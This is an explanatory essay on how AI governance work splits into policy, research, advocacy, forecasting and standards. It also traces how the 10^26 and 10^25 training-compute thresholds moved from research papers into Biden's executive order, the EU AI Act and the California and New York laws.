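# How AI governance work divides into policy, research, advocacy, forecasting and standards, and how these roles shape outcomes

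## The five roles and the organisations that fill them

AI governance is the body of laws, rules, norms, institutions and company practices that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It includes the European Union's AI Act, American export controls on advanced chips, technical standards for testing AI systems, and the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. People also use the term for the work of creating and shaping these things. Sam Clarke's introductory essay *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) defines it in this second sense and explicitly includes institutions other than governments.

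AI governance work divides into five roles. Some people write and adopt policy, while others research it, campaign for or against it, forecast what it will have to deal with, or set the standards that give it technical content. Many organisations fill more than one role. Distinguishing the roles is useful mainly because it lets us ask who contributed what to a particular law or standard.

### What each role produces and how it can fail

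Policy work means writing an idea into a law, rule or official decision, then adopting that text or carrying it out. It produces statutes, executive orders, export rules and regulators' guidance for the companies and agencies that have to comply. In the United States, the bodies that do this work include Congress, the state legislatures and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports of advanced AI chips. They hold what *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls formal power, meaning legal authority over money or rules. This power doesn't guarantee results. Stand-alone bills rarely pass Congress, so most changes have to be attached to a bill that must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, and they are often weakened or dropped before it does. A text that does pass can contain a loophole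 that makes it useless, which is one reason Clarke gives for caring about details. A higher authority can also undo it; for example, Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject, which lawyers call preemption.

Governance researchers study what the problems are, which goals to pursue and which measures would serve those goals. They publish papers, reports and memos for officials and their staff, for companies and, often, for each other. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington both do this work. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, is a typical example. It catalogues the actors in the field, the levers each can pull and how others might influence them. When this research fails, it is usually because nobody with power takes notice.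 Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, is quoted by 80,000 Hours as saying that if the test is getting policy implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time".

Research that reaches its readers can also mislead them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the existing evidence on AI is biased because companies disclose selectively, some effects are much easier to measure than others, and industry is entangled with the research. An official who waits for solid proof of a harm may be waiting for evidence that nobody has much reason to produce.

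Advocacy is work to pass or block a measure through lobbying, campaigning, public letters, protest or election spending. Advocates address decision-makers or the people who can put pressure on them, which in a democracy means voters. Two of the largest American groups are on opposite sides. Public First Action wants safeguards on AI, and in July 2026 it started a $15 million project to win Republicans and conservatives over to them (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Leading the Future, whose main donors are venture capitalists and the president of OpenAI, wants a single federal law to replace state laws.

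Advocates fail when they cannot reach the people they need. Humans First, a group that claims to speak for Donald Trump's political base on AI, may be an example. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites sources familiar with the administration who said nobody in the group had any access to the White House, though those sources may have had their own reasons for saying so. Advocates can also succeed in getting a harmful policy adopted, which Clarke warns may constrain later policies.

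A forecaster estimates when AI will reach given abilities or effects, and commits to a probability, a trend or a dated scenario. Epoch AI measures trends in computing power, cost and test scores, while the AI Futures Project writes scenarios and models timelines. Their readers, such as legislators, funders and researchers choosing a topic, have to decide how soon to act, and a wrong date can lead them to the wrong priorities. Clarke points out that if very powerful AI is close, slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising, and if it is very far off, the whole subject probably deserves less attention. A forecast can also be too vague to check, or correct but no help to a reader deciding what to do.

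Standards-setters write agreed technical or organisational requirements, either in a formal standards body or among companies. These requirements set out what engineers, compliance staff and auditors should test and how they should record it. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC do this for the AI Act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, develops methods for measuring the capabilities and reliability of AI models, and the Frontier Model Forum brings together companies that develop the most capable models. Standards can come too late, or be so general that any practice satisfies them. They can also become a non-binding substitute for law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary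 standards that favour AI firms.

The boundary between research and advocacy causes the most trouble, since an advocate can cite studies and a researcher can want a particular law. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of science policy between issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, and honest brokers, who bring evidence that widens the range of options. They applied this distinction to 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets on AI (agency files on proposed rules or requests for information), after removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

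This is suggestive, though citations are a thin measure of brokerage. A comment can carry a hundred references that all point the same way.

### Clarke's spectrum from strategy to implementation

Clarke arranges the work on a spectrum from foundational to applied. The essay covers longtermist AI governance, the part of the field motivated by concern for AI's very long-term effects, but the arrangement does not depend on that motive. Clarke guessed in 2022 that only about 60 people worked in longtermist AI governance.

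Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for high-level goals. For example, if most of the danger from advanced AI comes from AI agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend, governance should concentrate on whoever builds such agents first. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few actors will matter much, and most of the value will lie in influencing them.

Tactics research starts from a goal and looks for a plan. One of Clarke's examples is a set of practices that would let outsiders verify AI developers' claims about their own work. These practices are meant to improve oversight and reduce the pressure to cut corners for a competitive edge.

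The third step is policy development, which turns the plan into a recommendation that a policymaker could act on. This involves working out exactly what to ask for, how to word the request and the policy, and which local circumstances affect its chances. The fourth step, advocacy, includes deciding who should make the request, to whom, and when. One proposal had reached roughly this stage in 2022, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was urging government to commit to keeping AI out of the command systems for nuclear weapons. In the last step, implementation, civil servants or company staff put the policy into practice. Clarke leaves field-building (fellowships, courses, recruitment) out of this sequence because it adds people to the field rather than addressing the problem directly.

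Of the five roles, governance research includes strategy and tactics research. Policy work includes policy development and implementation, so it comes both before and after advocacy.

Clarke adds that insight sometimes flows "backwards" along this line. Advocates learn in meetings what an official cares about and what other players will accept, and the drafters then revise the proposal. Researchers do well to ask whether an answer could inform something politically feasible. *Don't Say "I Want to Work In AI Policy"* (henryj, 2025) describes much the same pipeline, from ideas through policy language to enforcement, but notes that the real process is much less linear, with people doing several steps or circling back. Journalists and grantmakers are involved in every step.

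A commenter on Clarke's essay asked for case studies of an idea that had gone all the way from strategy research to enacted policy, and doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet done so, though perhaps one had in climate change or nuclear risk. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Clarke wrote. Legislatures have since passed laws aimed at the most capable models, including California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. These laws weaken the commenter's doubt but don't remove it, because a law can pass without having begun as strategy research.

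Forecasting and standards only partly fit the line. Clarke puts forecasts of transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) under strategy research, because the arrival date affects which goals make sense. That is right for a technical report that other researchers read, but it works less well when forecasters publish for a mass audience or brief officials in person, because the forecast then serves partly as advocacy even if they propose no law. Clarke gives standards no step of their own and mentions international AI standards only in passing, as one policy tool that people might propose. When a legislature passes a general duty and leaves a standards body to specify what compliance involves, that body does its work after the vote and before implementation. Companies can also agree on a standard when no law is expected, and the same few staff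 may then draft it, press for it and carry it out.

### Other maps of the field

AISafety.com, a website that lists AI safety organisations and resources, also sorts them by activity, but into finer categories that aren't arranged as steps. *Map of AI Safety v2*, which announced the site's current map, lists sixteen categories. Advocacy, forecasting, governance and strategy each have their own, so forecasting is separate from strategy, whereas Clarke includes it in strategy. The map divides research into conceptual and empirical work, and has categories for funding, newsletters, podcasts and video, but none for standards.

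The map also has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, which is useful because older lists are out of date. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which appears often in Clarke's lists, closed in 2024, and the funder Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. The map helps readers find out which organisations exist, but not how one organisation's output becomes another's input, which Clarke's line shows.

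*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project still in its test phase, sorts actors into twelve kinds, including frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), chip and infrastructure firms, government, investors, philanthropies, and labour and civil society. It includes groups that a map of the AI safety world leaves out, such as trade unions. The categories don't describe the work each actor does. A union, for example, may lobby, publish research and bargain over a contract clause on AI in the same month.

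Several writers sort by belief instead. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, does so for journalists new to the subject, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American radio network NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies where a reader might expect two sides. The fullest political version comes from Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, names six groups active in American politics:

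- The Tech Right believes that AI means abundance, that regulation protects established firms and helps China, and that one federal law should displace state laws.
- The AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules on the leading companies now.
- AI Populists think the trouble lies in who controls AI rather than in the technology.
- AI Ethics gives priority to bias and discrimination.
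- MAGA Populists distrust the large technology companies from the right, and many of them oppose new data centres.
- Pragmatists, in Gage's phrase, "shape bill text, not campaigns".

Organisations with the same role can hold different beliefs. Leading the Future and Public First Action both spend money on elections but belong to opposed factions. A researcher, a lobbyist and a forecaster may also share every belief and have quite different jobs. The Pragmatists are an exception on Gage's list because they are defined largely by their role. Factions, unlike roles, explain why people in the same meeting talk past each other. The September 2026 edition of Gage's guide, *The AI Factions*, includes a glossary of words that mean different things to different camps. "Safety" can refer to human extinction, discrimination or the protection of children, and on the Tech Right it can be a code word for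 rules that big firms have bent to their own advantage. "Accountability" means testing models to one camp, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to another.

A commenter on Clarke's essay gives a related reason to be careful about inferring motives from activities. Clarke had listed CSET's work as part of the longtermist landscape, but the commenter thought very few people at CSET worked on AI from a longtermist point of view.

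### Why American groups split into several legal bodies

Tax law gives American organisations a strong reason to keep research and lobbying apart. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity, or 501(c)(3), from their taxable income, but the charity must accept limits on its political activity. A social welfare group, or 501(c)(4), has much more political freedom, though its donors don't get the deduction. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates it supports.

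| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts deductible as charity | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying on legislation | Limited | Unlimited | Limited |
| Election work | None for or against a candidate | Yes, if it is not the main activity | Its purpose, but no gifts to candidates |
| Donors' names public | Generally not | Generally not | Yes, though the original source may stay hidden |

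*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limit on lobbying by charities to 1934 and the ban on their campaigning to 1954. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, applies separate rules to lobbying and campaigning. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS held that social welfare groups may take part in campaigns and keep their exemption, provided that promoting social welfare remains their primary activity. Under the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Types of nonconnected PACs*, super PACs may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions.

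These rules allow a good deal of research. Lobbying means contacting legislators about legislation, urging the public to contact them, or otherwise advocating for or against legislation. According to Chung, it generally excludes nonpartisan analysis and research, testimony a legislature has officially requested, and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore send an agency comments on a proposed AI rule without using any of its lobbying allowance, but an email asking supporters to phone their senators about a bill counts towards it.

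How much lobbying is too much? By default the law says only that it may be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, and there is no fixed line, although courts have accepted shares of spending between 5% and 20%. A charity that wants a number can choose the expenditure test under section 501(h), which Congress created in 1976. Few do: Chung cites a 2012 estimate of under 2% of those eligible. The test works in brackets, like an income tax. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its exempt purposes, the sum is:

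20% × $500,000 + 15% × $500,000 + 10% × $500,000 + 5% × $500,000
= $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = **$250,000**

The table in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same $250,000 limit with a shorter formula, $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million. The charity could spend all of it on talking to legislators directly, but at most a quarter, $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the general public. The one-quarter limit is in the Code of Federal Regulations, and MultiState, a government-relations firm, still listed it as current in August 2026.

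If the charity spent $300,000 on direct lobbying, it would exceed its limit by $50,000 and owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying, normally measured over four years, ran above 150% of the limit, which in this case is $375,000. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A think tank with a budget of $40 million can therefore put 2.5% of it into lobbying, compared with 12.5% for the group that spends $2 million. Private foundations, which finance a lot of research, cannot use this test and must generally pay a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying.

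Groups usually get around the limit on lobbying by charities by running two organisations. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limit because Congress had merely declined to subsidise the group's lobbying and had not stopped it from speaking. The Court added that the group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and set up a separate 501(c)(3) to take deductible gifts for everything else. The two organisations can have very close ties. In 2008 the IRS decided not to pursue a charity for linking its website to the home page of a related social welfare group.

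Some networks also include super PACs. Public First Action works alongside several, some supporting Democrats and others Republicans. On the other side, Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) with links to Leading the Future, held roughly $50 million from undisclosed donors and launched an electoral arm in August 2026, according to Gage. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains the attraction: a super PAC must report its donors, but if a donor is another organisation, the people who first gave the money may remain unknown. AI companies and a few executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

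An organisation's legal form does not limit it to one role. Clarke describes CSET, a research body, as doing mostly tactics research, policy development and advocacy, but its maps of the semiconductor supply chain count as strategy research because they help to show which goals are within reach. CAISI, which is part of the US government, does research when it develops measurement methods and policy work when it evaluates American and foreign models for a federal department. It also coordinates testing with industry, which overlaps with standards-setting. 80,000 Hours says that the line between think tanks and advocacy organisations is blurry and that some nonprofits fit neither label.

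### The problem of proving influence

The same questions apply to any rule on AI: who had the idea, who turned it into text that a legislature, an agency or a company could use, who pressed for it, who decided, and how strong is the evidence that any of them made a difference? Documents often show who decided, and sometimes the rest of the sequence. Influence is harder to establish, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A senator who votes for a bill after meeting an advocacy group might have voted for it anyway.

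Successful measures also tend to have many contributors. By the time a bill passes, a think tank has published a report on it, a coalition has sent letters, a company has softened its opposition and a senator's aide has rewritten half the clauses. All of them can truthfully claim a part in the result, and groups that depend on donors have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. Fewer groups claim a part in failures, so the public record makes them look more influential than they are.

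A match between a rule and a group's wishes is, by itself, little evidence that the group influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Carpenter on this point, and the studies they review show how hard it is to find stronger evidence. Early work on federal rulemaking found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence. Later work by Yackee and others, with more data, found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced businesses get more of what they want. Large computational studies have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what the final rules contain.

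Even a citation by the agency is poor evidence that a comment influenced a rule. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record that will stand up in court. Tran and colleagues measured what evidence commenters supply, not what regulators do with it.

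Much influence leaves no written record. According to 80,000 Hours, the most successful think tanks build trust with staff and officials so that they can present an idea to the right person at the right moment, and their former employees take ideas with them into government. It is easy to credit *The Jungle* with the new meat safety laws that Congress passed four months after Upton Sinclair published it in 1906, but when years of patient work come before a sudden crisis, it is much harder to divide the credit between the work and the crisis. Credit is also hard to assign in elections. All ten candidates whom two AI Populist groups opposed in November 2026 lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

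Some evidence is nonetheless better than other evidence. A decision-maker's account is more credible when it credits somebody else. It also helps if a similar place without the campaign took a different course. The best evidence is a distinctive phrase or number that appears first in a research paper and later in a statute, since coincidence is unlikely. This establishes where the wording came from, but not whether the legislators would have passed much the same law with a different number.

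## The compute threshold: how a research measure became a number in law

A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which legal duties apply. The figure 10^26 appeared in a research paper in July 2023 and in an American executive order that October, and it is now in state laws in California and New York. The European Union chose 10^25. The documents let us follow these thresholds more closely than most ideas in AI governance.

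### Measuring a training run

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which its developer adjusts by running huge amounts of text or other data through it. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal overview, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Journalists often confuse this total with a speed. For example, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would require about 320 billion Nvidia A100 chips.

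One way to estimate the total is from the hardware. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiply by the number of chips and weeks, then reduce the result, because chips in a real training run work well below their top speed. The other way starts from the model and needs only a rule of thumb:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

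6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = **3.6 × 10^25 FLOP**

At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the training run is above the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. With the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold. Performing 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,700 A100s running at full speed for a year.

Researchers tracked training computation before legislators took an interest, because it helps to predict how good a model will be. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls as training computation grows. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a model that can do more can also do more harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) stress that each of these relationships is imprecise, and they call computation "only a very crude proxy for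 risk". Some abilities appear suddenly, performance on a few tasks gets worse with scale for a while, and the harm a model does depends heavily on who uses it and how well society can defend itself.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote the paper at the research centre GovAI, argue for regulating by a crude proxy because better measures arrive too late. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before its release, but a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. Computation is also hard to game, because a company can tune a model to score lower on a particular test, but with given algorithms it can't use much less computation without getting a weaker model. The measure also spares small firms, since by the paper's optimistic estimate the computing cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one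 of 10^26.

They recommend using the threshold as a first filter. Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should decide which safeguards the model needs. The cruder the measure, the cheaper and more reversible the resulting duties should be. EU law already takes this approach with online platforms. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates.

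The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, uses the same measure to define a ban. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a draft agreement that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model would use 36 times that much computation. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork but can then show that the model is harmless. A ban gives the developer no such chance, so justifying it takes much more than the correlation between computation and risk.

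### Executive Order 14110

The American threshold has several possible sources. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, testified about AI and defence to a Senate subcommittee. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large training runs, for example those above 10^27 bit operations (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). A bit operation is a smaller unit than a FLOP. If a 16-bit operation counts as sixteen bit operations, his example equals about 6 × 10^25 16-bit operations.

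In July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors published a paper on regulating frontier AI. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off for potentially dangerous models. On 19 September another RAND witness, Alstott (2023), used the same figure in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* proposed security requirements for models above 10^26 operations and described that as "several times larger than any AI system made before".

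President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks later. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The developer had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights (the trained parameters) and its safety test results. The legal basis and the reporting duty match Matheny's proposal, while the number matches Alstott's. Alstott had also asked for an independent assessment of each frontier model and the power to hold back unsafe ones, which the order did not include.

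In a September 2024 letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's job title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the threshold. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking both RAND and the order, which is a reason for caution about the letter's tone. But Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help before the order was signed, so the dispute is over how much RAND wrote. Both Matheny and Alstott had earlier worked in the White House on technology and national security.

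The number was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the executive order that set it in January 2025.

### Article 51 of the AI Act

In Europe the threshold fell by a factor of ten within nine days, and the documents don't show who changed it. In late 2023 the Council, which represents the member states, was negotiating the final text of the AI Act with the European Parliament, and participants discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. ORCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, suggested starting at 10^24, a level that only seven existing models exceeded. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to member states' representatives dated 28 November, contained a draft with a threshold of 10^26. By 7 December the compromise text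 had 10^25, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

The change mattered because no known model had reached 10^26. At 10^25 the law would cover GPT-4 and perhaps a few others. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, commented two days later that even 10^25 was too high because so few models crossed it.

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice explains how to meet these obligations. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold,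 and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

### California and New York

State legislators copied the federal figure and added a cost threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An earlier draft also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. This would have kept pace with better algorithms, but a company would have had to judge its own model's performance to know whether the law applied.

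Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and questioned whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation. A year later, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. The heaviest duties in that law fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also combines compute and revenue tests.

| Text | Computation | Further test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
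| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | None, but the presumption is rebuttable | Duties apply from August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Signed September 2025 |
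| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

### What research contributed

Researchers had much more influence on the form of these rules than on the number in them. Without their work, legislators would have had no quantity that was known before training, comparable between companies and already recorded for hundreds of models. The record of existing models also mattered in the bargaining. ORCG supported its argument with a count by Epoch AI, and Hacker used a similar count by The Future Society, a think tank.

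The figures were chosen for convenience, as nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations, or at 10^25. Alstott chose 10^26, which was above every existing model, and the EU ended up with 10^25, which covered the most capable ones. Even *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says only that the EU's figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. The biological threshold had even less evidence behind it, since there was little research on scaling in that field. Heim and Koessler published their defence of thresholds in 2024, after Biden had signed the order and the EU had reached its political agreement, and they noted that little had been written on the subject.

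This also makes 10^26 weaker evidence of RAND's influence, since anyone looking in 2023 for a round power of ten just above the largest models would have chosen it. The case that RAND influenced the order therefore rests mainly on the reported drafts and on the order's match with RAND's other proposals. The borrowing is clearer in California, because by 2024 the number was already in a federal order and a legislator could defend it as established practice. Wiener also defended the threshold on its merits, arguing that it was safe to leave out models below it because developers had tested them for highly hazardous capabilities.

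### How many models cross the line

New models soon exceed a compute threshold set just above the largest existing one, because training compute for leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

The forecast started with the total computing power available for AI. One source estimated that it was growing 3.4-fold a year, while historical data suggested 6.3-fold. The forecast gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for a central estimate of about 4.1-fold. It then assumed that training models for public release would use 40% of this computing power in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to serving users and running experiments.

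Kumar and Manning's last step was to divide the training budget among models of different sizes, using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database. The distribution was surprisingly stable from year to year when they measured each model against the largest of its year. In 2023, for example, the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for roughly 90% of all training computation. They ran the projection many times, varying the largest model's share of the total between 5% and 50%.

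| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models each year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

Fixed thresholds catch more new models every year because training runs across the field keep growing. If the threshold were instead set relative to the largest run, it would rise with the field, and the number of models it catches would hardly change, because the total budget for large models and the cost of each one both grow. A regulator with a fixed number of staff would find this much easier to plan for. But to be sure of its own legal position, a company would have to know the size of its competitors' largest runs, which is usually secret.

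Kumar and Manning point out that these aren't forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Some developers will never release their models in Europe, and some models were on the market before the EU's duties began. But companies that modify an existing model may take on duties of their own. The database omits models that nobody found notable, so the median forecasts are probably low.

The number of models above the thresholds rose quickly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists about 20 models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26 at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning put the totals at about 30 and 2 by April 2025. That count is more than a year and a half old, and today's totals must be higher, but it is hard to establish by how much. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only developer of models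 that reason at length before answering to have published details of its training, so outsiders have to estimate the rest.

No existing model met the 10^26 threshold when Biden's order set it, but models covered by the same threshold in SB 53 are already on sale.

### Efficiency and the problem of updating

The most common objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that, every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training compute. At that rate, abilities that required 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would need only about 6 × 10^23 three years later, far below any threshold now in law. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yacine Jernite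 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added that a small model with many users can do more damage than a large experimental one.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, it has to fall as algorithms improve, until it covers university laboratories and small firms. If it is meant to show regulators what the most advanced developers are about to release, it has to rise as the number of models grows.

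Erben and colleagues prefer the second purpose. They advise the EU to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models, raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year, because 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The wording of the Act supports them, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Their advice doesn't bind the Commission. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) still treated 10^25 as the operative figure in April 2026 and noted that the Act has no automatic formula for changing it.

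A rising threshold does leave a gap. Regulators see a dangerous ability when it first appears in a huge model, but two or three years later a model trained with much less compute may have it too, and nobody has to report that one. The best defence of the threshold is that the early warning gives time to prepare, even though it doesn't control the ability's later spread to smaller models.

### Distillation and computation after training

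A developer can also get a strong model without a large training run of its own, for example through distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can save up to about nine-tenths of the computation. With that saving, our example would need only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below the European threshold. They suggest that regulators count the saved computation toward the total.

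Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected data, raises a similar question. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out of the count because it usually used about 1% as much computation as the main run and developers repeat it constantly. But the AI Act's recitals include both fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in the total. By 2025 Heim had co-written the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting by default all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they would probably have advised differently a year earlier. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning.

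The Commission's AI Office proposed a separate cutoff for firms that modify somebody else's model, at a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office knew of no modification at the time that used that much compute.

A training threshold is harder to apply to the computation a model does when it is used. A model can work through a problem at length before it answers, and this can substitute for training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, but neither Biden's order nor the AI Act counted the extra computation towards the threshold. Unlike training, which is paid for once, this computation adds to the user's cost for every answer. That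 limits mass use but is less of an obstacle for someone who needs a few very good answers. The European Commission can designate models below the AI Act's threshold, but only if officials notice them.

### Unverified figures

All these rules depend on companies reporting their own numbers. Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check those numbers or detect a training run that a company had not disclosed.

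Erben and colleagues propose making developers calculate the total from both the hardware and the model, and report both results. The developer of our 400-billion-parameter model would declare 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from its parameters and tokens. If its chips ran at 40% of top speed, its hardware records should show about 480,000 A100-weeks. A large mismatch would be a reason to investigate, and so would a model that performed much better than expected for its declared computation. Cloud companies hold records that could confirm the figures, but it is unclear whether EU law allows the authorities to demand those records.

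A company that falsified both sets of figures consistently would pass this test. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool, but by one estimate Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, whistleblowers are probably the best chance of finding an undeclared run.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Many of these difficulties come from having to decide what counts as one model and which computation belongs to it. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding the question by regulating the company, perhaps once its annual spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. Its duties would cover everything it does, including models it uses internally and never sells, and it couldn't escape them by splitting a training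 run or moving computation from training to use.

A spending threshold has the opposite weakness to a model threshold. It can cover a company that spends heavily on AI but builds nothing dangerous, and miss a small team with an efficient method. Accountants can also move spending between subsidiaries, though auditors have long experience of checking accounts and none of checking FLOP.

California and New York have borrowed only part of this idea. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. The revenue test exempts small developers, but it can't extend these duties to a capable model trained with less computation. Revenue is also a less reliable sign than spending that a company is working at the frontier. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train one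 of the largest models and still fall outside those duties.

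## California's frontier AI law: five roles in one bill

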